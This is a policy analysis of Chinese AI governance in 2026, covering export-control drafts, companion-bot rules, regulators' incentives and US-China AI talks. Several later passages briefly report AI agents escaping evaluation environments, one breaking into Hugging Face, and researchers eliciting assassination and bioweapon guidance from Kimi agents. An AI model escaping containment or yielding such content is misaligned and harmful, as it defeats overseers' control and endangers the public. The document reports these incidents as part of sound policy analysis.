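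Companies already have to register on a MOFCOM website before exporting any of the 40 technologies. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) has required this since 16 October. The requirement covers selling the technology, licensing it to users abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner, including in deals already under way. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. ChinaTalk found no precedent for the registration requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

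Zaobao, citing state media, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models for open release and overseas licensing. Officials therefore now learn about some weights before their public release, which the filing system does not ensure.

None of the information MOFCOM lists concerns safety. But its announcement leaves the exact contents of the form to the online system, so the ministry could probably add a question about cyber tests without waiting for the new catalogue. It would also have to find someone able to judge the results and make companies wait for a decision, since automatic licences would leave no time for a review.

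### A worked example

Suppose Moonshot finishes a new model with 2 trillion parameters and wants to publish the weights. It would first check the model's training data and cyber abilities against the draft's bans. If it found no problem, it would register the release, as MiniMax did. The form includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be aimed at open-source releases. The announcement requires registration and does not mention approval, so Moonshot could apparently publish as soon as it registered. Under the new catalogue it would need a licence, which MOFCOM would issue automatically.

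Once the weights were public, any foreign data centre could run them without a Chinese licence. Moonshot's unpublished training code would still be subject to export controls.

If Moonshot kept the weights private, which rules applied would depend on who ran the model and where. The table sets out the main choices.

| What Moonshot does | Duty since 16 October 2026 | If MOFCOM adopts the draft |
|---|---|---|
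| Publishes the weights | Register | Automatic licence, unless a ban applies |
| Serves foreign users from computers in China | Apparently none | None |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Unclear | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign company | Register | Ordinary licence |

In the third case, Moonshot would move the technology out of China without selling or licensing it, so none of the listed grounds for registration clearly fits. The new catalogue would settle that point, because MOFCOM has said that running a restricted model abroad counts as an export. The ministry would issue automatic licences where the risk is fairly easy to control, such as when a company runs the model on its own overseas cloud. Moonshot rents computing power abroad, and in the answers ITHome reprinted, the ministry did not explain whether a rented server counts as a company's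 own. If it doesn't, Moonshot might have to use the ordinary procedure, and the American limits on computing power would apply as well.

The example shows that the rules depend little on how dangerous a model is. Unless a ban applies, Moonshot can give the weights to everyone more easily than to one foreign customer, even though it could check who that customer was and cut that customer off later.

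### What the developers changed

Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson report that recent Chinese models are also better at cyber defence. Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

Ding and Anderson present these steps as following the October draft, but they quote no company that gives the draft as its reason. The timing allows several explanations. Z.ai's security review of GLM-5.3, for example, came before the draft. Z.ai had also taken part in MOFCOM's consultations, and officials had begun work on the revision in the first half of the year, according to etnet. Companies could have acted on what they heard in those consultations, where the ministry discussed strict controls and monitoring for the most advanced models, according to FDD.

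How a company weakens a model also affects how early it has to decide to do so. If Tencent removed hacking material from Hy4's main training data, it probably made that decision well before 16 October. If it trained a nearly finished model to refuse more requests, a few weeks would have been enough. Dated training records would help establish when it decided.

Worry about misuse could explain the weaker cyber abilities even if there was no new rule. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would make real harm possible. Moonshot had a more specific reason, since the British test of Kimi K3 had publicly shown that the model lacked cyber controls. American companies had also spent months restricting the models most capable of hacking, so a Chinese company could have been copying them.

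Fear of American sanctions is a weaker explanation. Companies such as Z.ai sell through American cloud services and have reason to avoid a reputation for helping hackers. But the main American complaint in the autumn was that Chinese developers had copied American models, and reducing their own models' cyber abilities would not address that.

The cyber changes make the models less useful to some customers, so commercial advantage does little to explain them, but it fits Alibaba's decision well. A company that keeps its weights closed can charge everyone who uses the model, and Alibaba owns the cloud to run it on. It had already kept Qwen3-Max's weights closed in September 2025, more than a year before the draft. The draft gave it little new reason to do so, since MOFCOM promised automatic licences for open releases. ChinaTalk thinks the draft even gives developers an incentive to release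 large open models before the rules become final.

The draft, or the consultations before it, therefore probably contributed to the cyber changes at Tencent and Moonshot, though worries about misuse may have been enough to cause them. It probably had little to do with Alibaba's closed weights. Comparing the versions a developer sells inside China and abroad would better separate the two explanations. If the developer kept full cyber abilities in the domestic version and reduced them only in the export version, the export rules would be the likely cause, because a company worried about misuse would reduce them in both.

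The changes may also be modest, since one Moonshot model still did well on a cyber test after the company removed cyber-related training data. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no method could eliminate the risk.

### Manus and investment abroad

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and NDRC then led a security review. In April 2026 NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the already completed purchase, worth about $2 billion, according to *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears 2026). FDD reports that officials were still investigating in July whether Manus had broken export control law.

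NDRC relied on its power to review investments for security, not on the export catalogue. The October draft would give the government another way to stop such a sale by requiring a company to get a licence before letting a foreign buyer take control of restricted technology. ChinaTalk believes a company could no longer avoid this requirement by moving its headquarters abroad first.

Other measures make it harder for technology and companies to leave China. FDD mentions June 2026 regulations that restrict outbound investment (money and assets that Chinese investors put into businesses abroad). These limits can affect a founder long before any sale, for instance when setting up or funding a foreign company. In MOFCOM's talks with developers and chipmakers that summer, officials also asked how to keep leading start-ups out of Western hands, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export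 controls on AI models and chips*.

The Manus order shows that the party-state can reverse a completed deal between Meta and a company based in Singapore. Hogue-Spears sees it as a sign that Beijing regards AI companies as strategic assets. Neither Hogue-Spears nor ChinaTalk mentions any official concern about what Manus's agents might do, and an agent is no easier to contain under Chinese ownership than under Meta's.

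### Human control and strategic advantage

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits the aim of preventing misuse, and the spokesperson gave a plausible example: terrorists or criminals might use such technology against critical systems. It is harder to see how the draft would keep AI under human control, because a developer can lose control of an agent on its own network in Hangzhou without exporting anything. The draft also would not stop anyone from selling the same hacking technology inside China, although other laws might.

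Outside analysts mostly see a bid for strategic advantage. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura pointed out in The Straits Times that China has a growing edge in AI, solar power and biotechnology. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave national security and preventing the loss of core technologies as reasons for the update. etnet reports that in late November MOFCOM and seven other departments published a plan that encourages AI companies to sell services abroad while preventing "technology outflow". Under that policy, an American company could pay to use a Chinese model but could not easily learn how to build one.

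The strongest evidence for this reading is MOFCOM's promise to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead, since there is little point in guarding a method that foreigners already have. A list meant to prevent harm would need a different rule, because malware that can shut down a power station is still dangerous after a better version appears.

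China's leaders may not see the two aims as separate. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi said that protecting intellectual property affects national security. But the aims conflict over a model like Kimi K3. Letting anyone download it helped it win foreign users and also made it available to hackers. MOFCOM proposes to license the next model of that kind automatically unless one of the bans applies.

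## Why these powers have mostly served content control and industrial policy

Chinese officials have used most of their powers over AI companies to control what people read or to build up an industry, and much less often to prevent severe harm. A rule that would automatically license the open release of a model like Kimi K3 fits that pattern. At least six explanations are possible, and they lead to different expectations about what officials would do in 2026.

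### How far the pattern holds

The most developed tools serve content control: the filing system, the special rights in ByteDance's bylaws and most of CAC's 2026 enforcement campaign. The guidance funds, computing vouchers and preference for Chinese chips serve industrial policy. But several of the harshest actions fit neither category. Financial regulators stopped Ant's listing, the market regulator fined Alibaba under antitrust law, and CAC acted against Didi, and reportedly DeepSeek and Moonshot, over data.

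Even the early content rules had aims besides controlling content. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to a party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms chose what users read. CAC's final version also protected delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and it let users turn recommendations off. The Carnegie Endowment found that platforms added this option, but that the order to "actively transmit positive energy" was too vague to enforce.

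Content control has nonetheless shaped the models themselves more than any other official demand. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) describes a chatbot in Uganda whose makers adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to a local language. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. One chatbot can't show how common this is, but it suggests that changes made to satisfy Chinese censors can persist after foreign developers modify a model.

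No published case shows officials delaying a model or punishing its developer because the model's capabilities posed a frontier risk. During 2026 they began to prepare for such cases, with a policy that mentions loss of control, an order to develop a mandatory standard for AI agents and a proposed ban on exporting some malicious-code technology. These are still plans and drafts. Officials may have gone further in private.

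### The rules on AI companions

The rules on AI companions, which CAC and four other bodies issued in April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, clearly reflect the older priorities. They define a companion as a service that imitates a human personality to maintain a continuing emotional relationship with the user. The definition excludes customer service, work assistants and educational tools.

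Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the list of banned content opens, as in earlier rules, with subversion, separatism and violations of socialist core values. It then adds encouragement of suicide, emotional manipulation, and flattery that makes users dependent. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and need a guardian's consent before offering other companion services to children under 14. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users of any age how long they have been talking.

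Officials had reason to worry about children. A research centre surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025, and over 20 per cent said they wanted to talk only to AI, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba began removing user-created characters from Doubao and Qwen before the rules took effect. The largest fine in the rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is too small to matter to either company. They were probably more worried about a suspension, or about annoying a regulator they deal with every month. Enforcing the rules on users has been harder. Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* says that some minors have found ways around the safeguards.

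CAC also took care not to hurt the industry too much. Its December 2025 draft would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) expected CAC to soften this requirement because almost every developer trains on such data. The final rules require separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Over the same months, CAC tightened its protections for children, according to AI Safety in China.

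### The regulator's origins

One explanation for CAC's focus on content rules is that the party created the agency to control content, which Sheehan calls its reason for existing. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An official with both jobs is more likely to lose them over a political scandal online than over an accident in a developer's test network.

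CAC's recent work doesn't fit this explanation well. If the explanation is right, CAC should treat each new AI product mainly as a source of forbidden content and leave other dangers to other agencies. But it has taken on data security and emotional dependence, and it is now responsible for the mandatory agent standard. In 2023 Sheehan doubted that CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved on to matters such as frontier research, but three years later it still has the lead on agents.

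CAC's origins also can't explain why China's leaders left so much of AI to it. They could have given responsibility for frontier models to the science ministry, which ran AI policy until about 2020, or created a new body.

### Carnegie's policy cycle

The Carnegie Endowment attributes this to a cycle in which leaders tighten control over the economy and technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel weak. Carnegie divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

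| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident, above all in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Action against platforms, first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT and American chip controls | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
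| Since early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Unsettled |

The best evidence comes from the third period, when CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI after scholars objected in public and Baidu lobbied in private. The NDRC gained influence in the same period, partly through a requirement that agencies assess how new rules would affect the economy.

Carnegie says that technological confidence and growth moved together until 2025, but the first period in its history, 2017 to 2020, is an exception. Growth was healthy then, yet policy was still loose. Confidence in technology may therefore matter more than the economy, though four periods are too few to separate their effects.

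A bigger limitation of the cycle here is that it explains how strict the rules are but not what they cover, since content came first in strict and lenient periods alike. Carnegie also offers a different reason for some of the easing. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan does less damage than a post that millions of people share. Officials may have eased the rules because they came to see chatbots as less of a threat, whatever they thought of the economy.

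For 2026 the cycle gives no clear forecast, because confidence and the economy pull in opposite directions.

### What officials can see

Officials can easily catch forbidden output from a model. A user can take a screenshot, the app displays the model's filing number, and someone at the company is responsible for content. A dangerous ability is harder to catch because it may stay hidden until a skilled tester or an attacker draws it out. If the attacker used downloaded weights, investigators may never learn which model was involved. An official who misses forbidden output can expect trouble within days, but may have changed jobs before a missed ability causes any harm.

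This explanation is inferred from officials' incentives, not from their own statements. The way they write rules on less visible problems gives it some support. Emotional dependence can't be seen in a single answer, so the companion rules rely on things a company can count: two hours of use, a user's age, and the 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users that trigger a new safety assessment. The October export draft likewise relies on counts of parameters and training calculations.

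Officials do pay attention to some hidden problems. CAC has made data security one of its main concerns, even though a data leak is at least as hard to spot as a dangerous ability. But it apparently learned of the alleged leaks at DeepSeek and Moonshot from an American company's report, which suggests that officials act on hidden problems once somebody else exposes them.

So one would expect rules to follow public incidents, and in 2026 they often did. The May policy on agents and the June order for a standard came after the warnings about OpenClaw in February and March. CAC's 1 September warning about models escaping their test environments followed Kimi K3's escape during a British test in August.

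### Skill in one place, authority in another

Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with the power to act on the results.

In China the power is also divided. CAC can refuse a filing but has no authority over investment. The foreign ministry speaks abroad about AI safety but cannot give orders to the agencies that regulate companies at home. The commerce ministry can open a case against a company, but the NDRC may take it over, as it did with Manus.

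The division continues at the top of the party. Cai Qi, the fifth-ranking member of its highest committee, sits above CAC and helps oversee ideology and national security. Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth, oversees economic planning and technology. Asia Society believes Xi Jinping has deliberately balanced such portfolios. If a safety test threatened to delay an important model, the dispute could reach Cai and Ding, so a mid-level official would have good reason not to start it.

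Most of the expertise in testing models is in institutes that cannot stop a release. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risk in July 2025. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has had a safety institute in Beijing since February 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it is a network that does no testing itself, though several of its members do.

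The United States government has a similar gap, yet the leading American developers publish more about dangerous capabilities than their Chinese counterparts. Something besides the gap must therefore affect what companies do. One practical difference is that the American testing centre has agreements to examine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Asia Society found no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers.

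Lack of skill may result from priorities as well as shape them. According to Sheehan, CAC officials knew little about algorithms when they first met companies to discuss filings, and company staff had to explain things with metaphors. The officials learned because their superiors wanted the job done.

A government with this gap would name frontier risks in its documents long before it required anyone to test for them. It would leave the drafting to technical committees and start with the risk of cyber attacks, an area where it already employs experts.

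### Competition, abroad and between cities

Safety tests take time, and Chinese officials want their companies to catch up with American ones. Singer and Sheehan think that Chinese AI companies may face the heaviest compliance burden in the world, and that officials have spent three years trying to lighten it so that the companies can compete.

Local governments have their own reasons to be lenient. Cheng and Lim explain that the party judges local officials partly on growth and on how well they develop favoured industries such as AI. Cities therefore compete for companies, and some let a company start before the rules are ready. In 2022 Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis commercially, although China had no national law on who was liable for an accident. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 driverless taxis in the city, and one collided with a pedestrian that year. In Shenzhen the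 delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in 2021 and got approval from the national aviation regulator in 2023.

Companies also help write the rules. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on the national political advisory body to propose policies for self-driving cars. Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the national legislature.

None of Cheng and Lim's examples of lenient enforcement involves a chatbot. The provinces that let taxis and drones start early also help CAC examine filings and joined its 2026 campaign. Local leniency does not seem to extend to political content. It probably matters most for rules that cost companies money and have no powerful supporter in Beijing, and a test for biological risk could easily be such a rule.

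If this explanation is right, officials would drop expensive requirements, keep valuable technology in China and avoid delaying launches. They would also have a reason to restrict exports even while relaxing rules at home.

### Confidence that AI can be governed

Chinese officials may also see less need for drastic measures. They generally treat AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

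Chinese state media reacted with suspicion when Americans proposed slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. In September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for a more moderate pace of development. China Daily called their appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman criticised fearmongering.

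The suspicion had some basis. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), Anthropic had published a paper in May urging Washington to do more to slow China's AI. A Chinese reader could reasonably ask whether a later call for restraint had the same purpose. Not all Chinese commentary was hostile. An analysis from Fudan University noted that the pause Anthropic had in mind would need verification and the participation of laboratories in several countries, including China. In June, People's Daily Online (2026) complained about American smears but also argued for cooperation on AI governance.

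These articles are better evidence of state media's views of American companies than of officials' views of the risk. Officials could distrust those companies and still take the risk seriously. In September 2024, a framework written under CAC's guidance said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. CNA quotes Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently.

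One difference is that officials may expect the danger to come from foreign models. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he named one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. An official who shares that view would strengthen Chinese networks first and might see capable Chinese models as part of the defence.

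Officials' confidence that they can govern AI should lead to limits on what agents may do, ways to monitor and stop them, and rapid adoption, but not to a limit on training. These officials may still accept delays. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while CAC finished its rules.

### Whether content control prepared the ground

In all six explanations, the focus on content kept officials from other work. Sheehan's research supports a more favourable view. He describes the algorithm registry as a tool that regulators can reuse for later rules, and he thinks they learned what to ask through their early, awkward meetings with companies.

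The companion rules support his view. CAC took a procedure it had built for content and used it to examine how companies deal with suicidal users, how long people stay online and how old they are. Companies must assess a service before launch, after a major change in its technology, or when it creates a risk to national security. They must restrict or suspend the service if they discover a serious danger. App stores must check that the assessment exists. If a company skips the assessment, CAC can order one and inspect the premises. A rule on frontier models could keep most of this design but require an assessment when a model gains a new cyber ability, instead of when a service reaches a certain number of users.

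Officials have also learned to write rules and technical standards together. The rules on labelling AI-generated content and the standard that explains how to do it took effect on the same day in September 2025. TC260 invited proposals for a companion standard while CAC was still revising the rules.

The existing system is poorly suited to some frontier risks, though. Latham & Watkins expect the companion rules to exclude services that a company uses internally or for research, because these do not reach the public. A model can still escape during such use. People who have examined thousands of chatbot answers know how to run an inspection and how companies try to get through one, but they have had little practice watching an agent use tools. Content tests also take up staff time that developers could spend testing for dangerous capabilities.

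### Which explanations fit 2026

| Explanation | What one would expect in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's origins | CAC concentrates on content and leaves agents to others | Its campaign was mostly about content, but it also took charge of the agent standard |
| Policy cycle | Tighter rules if confidence wins, looser ones if the economy does | Some of each |
| Visibility | Officials respond to incidents and regulate what they can count | Agent rules followed the OpenClaw warnings; the export draft counts parameters and calculations |
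| Expertise and divided authority | Documents name frontier risks before anyone has to test for them; cyber comes first | Both |
| Competition | Officials relax costly duties and keep technology in China | A softer companion rule on training data; a draft that guards core technology |
| Confidence in control | Limits on how agents operate, none on training | The May policy follows this approach |

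China has moved faster to regulate emotional dependence on AI companions than loss of control over AI. A Chinese safety framework named dependence on companions as a risk in September 2025, and binding rules on it took effect ten months later. The same series of frameworks had included loss of control since September 2024, but the mandatory agent standard, which may or may not address it, is due more than three years after that date.

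Visibility and expertise seem to best explain why officials did more about AI companions than about loss of control. Officials had years of practice in limiting children's time on video games, and they could measure the companion problem in hours and ages. They had neither advantage with loss of control. Belief does not explain the difference, since officials had put both risks in writing. Public incidents in China don't explain it either, because Singer and Sheehan knew of no highly publicised Chinese suicide connected with a companion, and Chinese experts mostly cited an American case. Competition explains little better, since companions were popular commercial products and companies gave up features to comply. Protecting children is popular almost everywhere, which probably helped too.

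Competition explains most of the export draft, especially the plan to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. It explains the ban on malicious-code technology less well, since a ban gives up foreign sales. Available expertise explains the ban better, because China has many people who can recognise an attack tool.

CAC has begun to write rules outside its old field of content control, but it still does most of its checking inside it. Its officials spent most of the 2026 campaign on filings, labels, fakes and harmful content, even though the campaign's list of targets included the safety management of open-source models. This could be because of the agency's origins or because its staff lack the skill to check anything else, and we can't tell which from the campaign alone.

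The softened consent rule for AI companions is consistent with both competition and Carnegie's cycle. But officials driven mainly by economic worry would be unlikely to order a mandatory standard for agents seven weeks after asking industry to adopt them faster. If they were driven mainly by confidence, they would have had less reason to give the standard's drafters 18 months. A simpler explanation for both decisions is that officials had decided agents needed binding rules but did not yet have the expertise to write them.

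## What would turn these powers towards frontier risk

The party-state has already had to write rules in a hurry for an unfamiliar technology. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. The scandal led to a prison sentence, a new criminal offence and a national system of ethics reviews. The case gives some idea of how an AI incident might prompt officials to act, and how long they might take.

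### The gene-edited babies

He Jiankui had tried to make the girls resistant to HIV. Fertility rules from 2003 already prohibited editing embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty. The website of the People's Daily first presented the births as a breakthrough, then deleted the story. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly condemned the experiment, and a world conference on gene editing was about to open in Hong Kong. Nobody could yet tell whether the girls had been harmed, but anger among Chinese scientists and embarrassment abroad seem to have been enough to make the state act.

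| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | Health officials order an inquiry; the science ministry stops He's research |
| January 2019 | Investigators in Guangdong report that He forged an ethics approval |
| July 2019 | Party leaders approve a national committee on the ethics of science |
| December 2019 | A Shenzhen court sentences He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally |
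| December 2020 | The legislature makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison |
| October 2023 | Ministries publish rules on ethics reviews for the life sciences, medicine and AI |
| May 2026 | A regulation on clinical research with new biomedical techniques, first drafted in February 2019, takes effect |

Officials gave orders within days, but creating the new crime took 25 months and issuing the detailed regulation took more than seven years. On the same schedule, an AI incident in January 2027 would lead to summonses that month and a new criminal offence in February 2029.

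The criminal law covers a narrow act that a court can easily recognise. The wider duty to review research went mostly to institutions' own committees. The AI ethics measures of April 2026 follow that model, so the 2018 scandal has already affected AI developers, though only weakly.

Beijing had little to lose by punishing He Jiankui, who had no important industry behind him. A leading AI developer has investors, a city that wants it to grow and a place in national plans. He had also hidden his work, whereas a developer could cause an accident while obeying every rule. The state would probably act more slowly against an AI developer than it did in his case.

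### A harmful incident in China

If an agent built on a Chinese model shut down a hospital's network in Chengdu, CAC would probably hear of it the same day, because network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025. AI Safety in China has also reported on an emergency response standard for AI. CAC could summon the developer under the Cybersecurity Law and suspend its service within days. New test requirements would come later, followed by a new law.

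The OpenClaw episode suggests that officials don't need a disaster to start writing rules. They ordered a mandatory standard for AI agents less than five months after the first public warning, although the danger was mostly leaked data. An attack that closed a hospital would presumably get a faster response.

The official response would depend largely on the kind of harm. Fraud would probably lead to more labels and identity checks, while an attack on a network could lead to cyber tests. A loss of control would be harder to show, because investigators would need logs to prove that the AI agent had exceeded its instructions. Without them, the authorities might prosecute only the user. Even a serious incident in China would not turn official attention to frontier risk if a court jailed a hacker and no agency asked the developer what it had tested.

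Officials might never hear of an accident inside a company. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) describes a draft law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would require whistleblower systems. Under the draft, a company that retaliated against an employee for reporting a safety problem would owe at least twelve months' wages. Scholars' drafts sometimes influence legislation. A professor at Renmin University led one for the personal data law in 2019, and the legislature adopted a somewhat similar law in 2021.

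### Incidents abroad and with Chinese models

Three incidents in 2026 tested whether Chinese officials would respond to events outside China or to misuse of a Chinese model. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment. Mint reported that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

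Officials responded, mostly in speeches. Wang Lihong of CAC gave her warning about escaping models on 1 September. Nine days later, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that the regulator had flagged biological risks from AI as well as loss of control. In November an NDRC official cited the year's incidents when he promised disclosure rules.

CAC reportedly sent officials to Moonshot's offices over the alleged data leak to Anthropic, but it is not known to have done so after Kimi K3's escape a few weeks earlier. Moonshot might have broken a law in the data case, whereas the escape harmed nobody and did not clearly break any Chinese rule. Officials may have raised the escape with the company privately.

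Foreign incidents are most likely to affect technical standards first, because they give drafters real cases to design tests around. If CAC's draft mandatory agent standard omitted containment during development, that would suggest the incidents had not influenced the agency much.

### Measured capability

Test scores could warn officials before anyone gets hurt. Concordia AI measures leading models for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risk. Its index combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards hold, so a very capable model can still score low. An earlier summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, gives the rise in the highest score over one year:

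| Risk | Rise in the record score |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 31% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Chemical | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

In July 2026 Concordia launched a second version of its monitoring platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The rise is worrying, but it is a rise in the record, which can never fall even if most new models are safer than the old ones. In the earlier results, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models reached early peaks in cyber risk and then improved, while the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. The new platform may also use different tests, so the severalfold rise cannot simply be added to the earlier percentages. Concordia's May 2026 report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control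 had stagnated, as would happen if developers mostly trained their models to refuse requests.

Concordia cannot delay a model's release. Its results would affect a release only if TC260 set a threshold for its scores or CAC asked for the scores in a filing. No agency is known to have done either since August.

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can please officials. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is dangerous, but it is also a national achievement and useful to the army. If a state laboratory recorded such a result and CAC accepted the model anyway, more testing probably wouldn't help.

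### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

Xi could make frontier risk a priority for every agency at once. In July 2026 he gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference, his first in the event's nine years. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes two main themes: spreading the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries, and keeping AI safe. A leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

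A speech by Xi normally reaches companies through ministries' plans and party study sessions. The commerce ministry and NDRC have both used his language about keeping AI under human control. TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September. In October Concordia reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, though this may be unrelated to Xi's speech.

But officials had used strong language about loss of control before Xi spoke. The Standard reported that an expert commentary on CAC's website had said the 2025 framework was meant to guard against AI "breaking loose" and threatening human survival. At the conference, however, people close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Developers treated it as a compliance matter, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. These conversations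 took place in the same week as the speech, so they cannot show what it changed later.

After the gene-editing scandal, party leaders approved a committee with a defined job. An equivalent step for AI would be to give one agency the power to test frontier models and stop their release. Asia Society thinks Beijing still lacks an evaluator with clear authority to do this. If Xi gave a similar speech in July 2027 and still no such agency existed, his interest would look mainly diplomatic.

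Graylin expects Chinese officials to respond better to proposals about criminals and terrorists than to warnings about a model escaping human control. Xi's support might therefore lead first to tests for cyber and biological misuse.

### The security services

The Ministry of State Security has powers that CAC lacks, and it has become more interested in AI. In September its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article in CAC's magazine. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he called for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight. Laws on research and development could apply to a model months before its developer files it with CAC.

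The ministry could also provide the secrecy that serious biological and cyber tests need. It knows how to protect test material and can make a company cooperate.

But Chen's list of dangers suggests other priorities. He described hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours, foreign spies collecting data, and Chinese users putting sensitive information into foreign AI products. He also warned that AI makes it easier to find flaws in networks and write malicious software. In China Daily's account, he did not mention models escaping their developers' control. CAC's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot, which became public later that month, closely matched his warning about data.

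The planned platform would be a good test of what the ministry wants. It could collect Chinese developers' reports of escapes or watch for rumours and foreign hackers. Beijing has not proposed the independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic advocates, so the platform would probably depend on what developers and officials chose to send it.

### Talks with the United States

An agreement with Washington could give Beijing a reason to ask developers for information. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, ending a two-year freeze, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they held the first round in September, during trade negotiations in the United States.

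Later that month Xi visited Washington. The two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to create a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House gave the same outline in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

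The incident channel could lead fairly directly to safety practice. If an agent escaped from DeepSeek's network and attacked an American company, Beijing could warn Washington only if DeepSeek had told Beijing. A government that took the channel seriously would therefore need a domestic reporting rule that defined an incident, set a deadline and imposed a penalty for failing to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

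Expectations for November were higher. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced much less in public:

- Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
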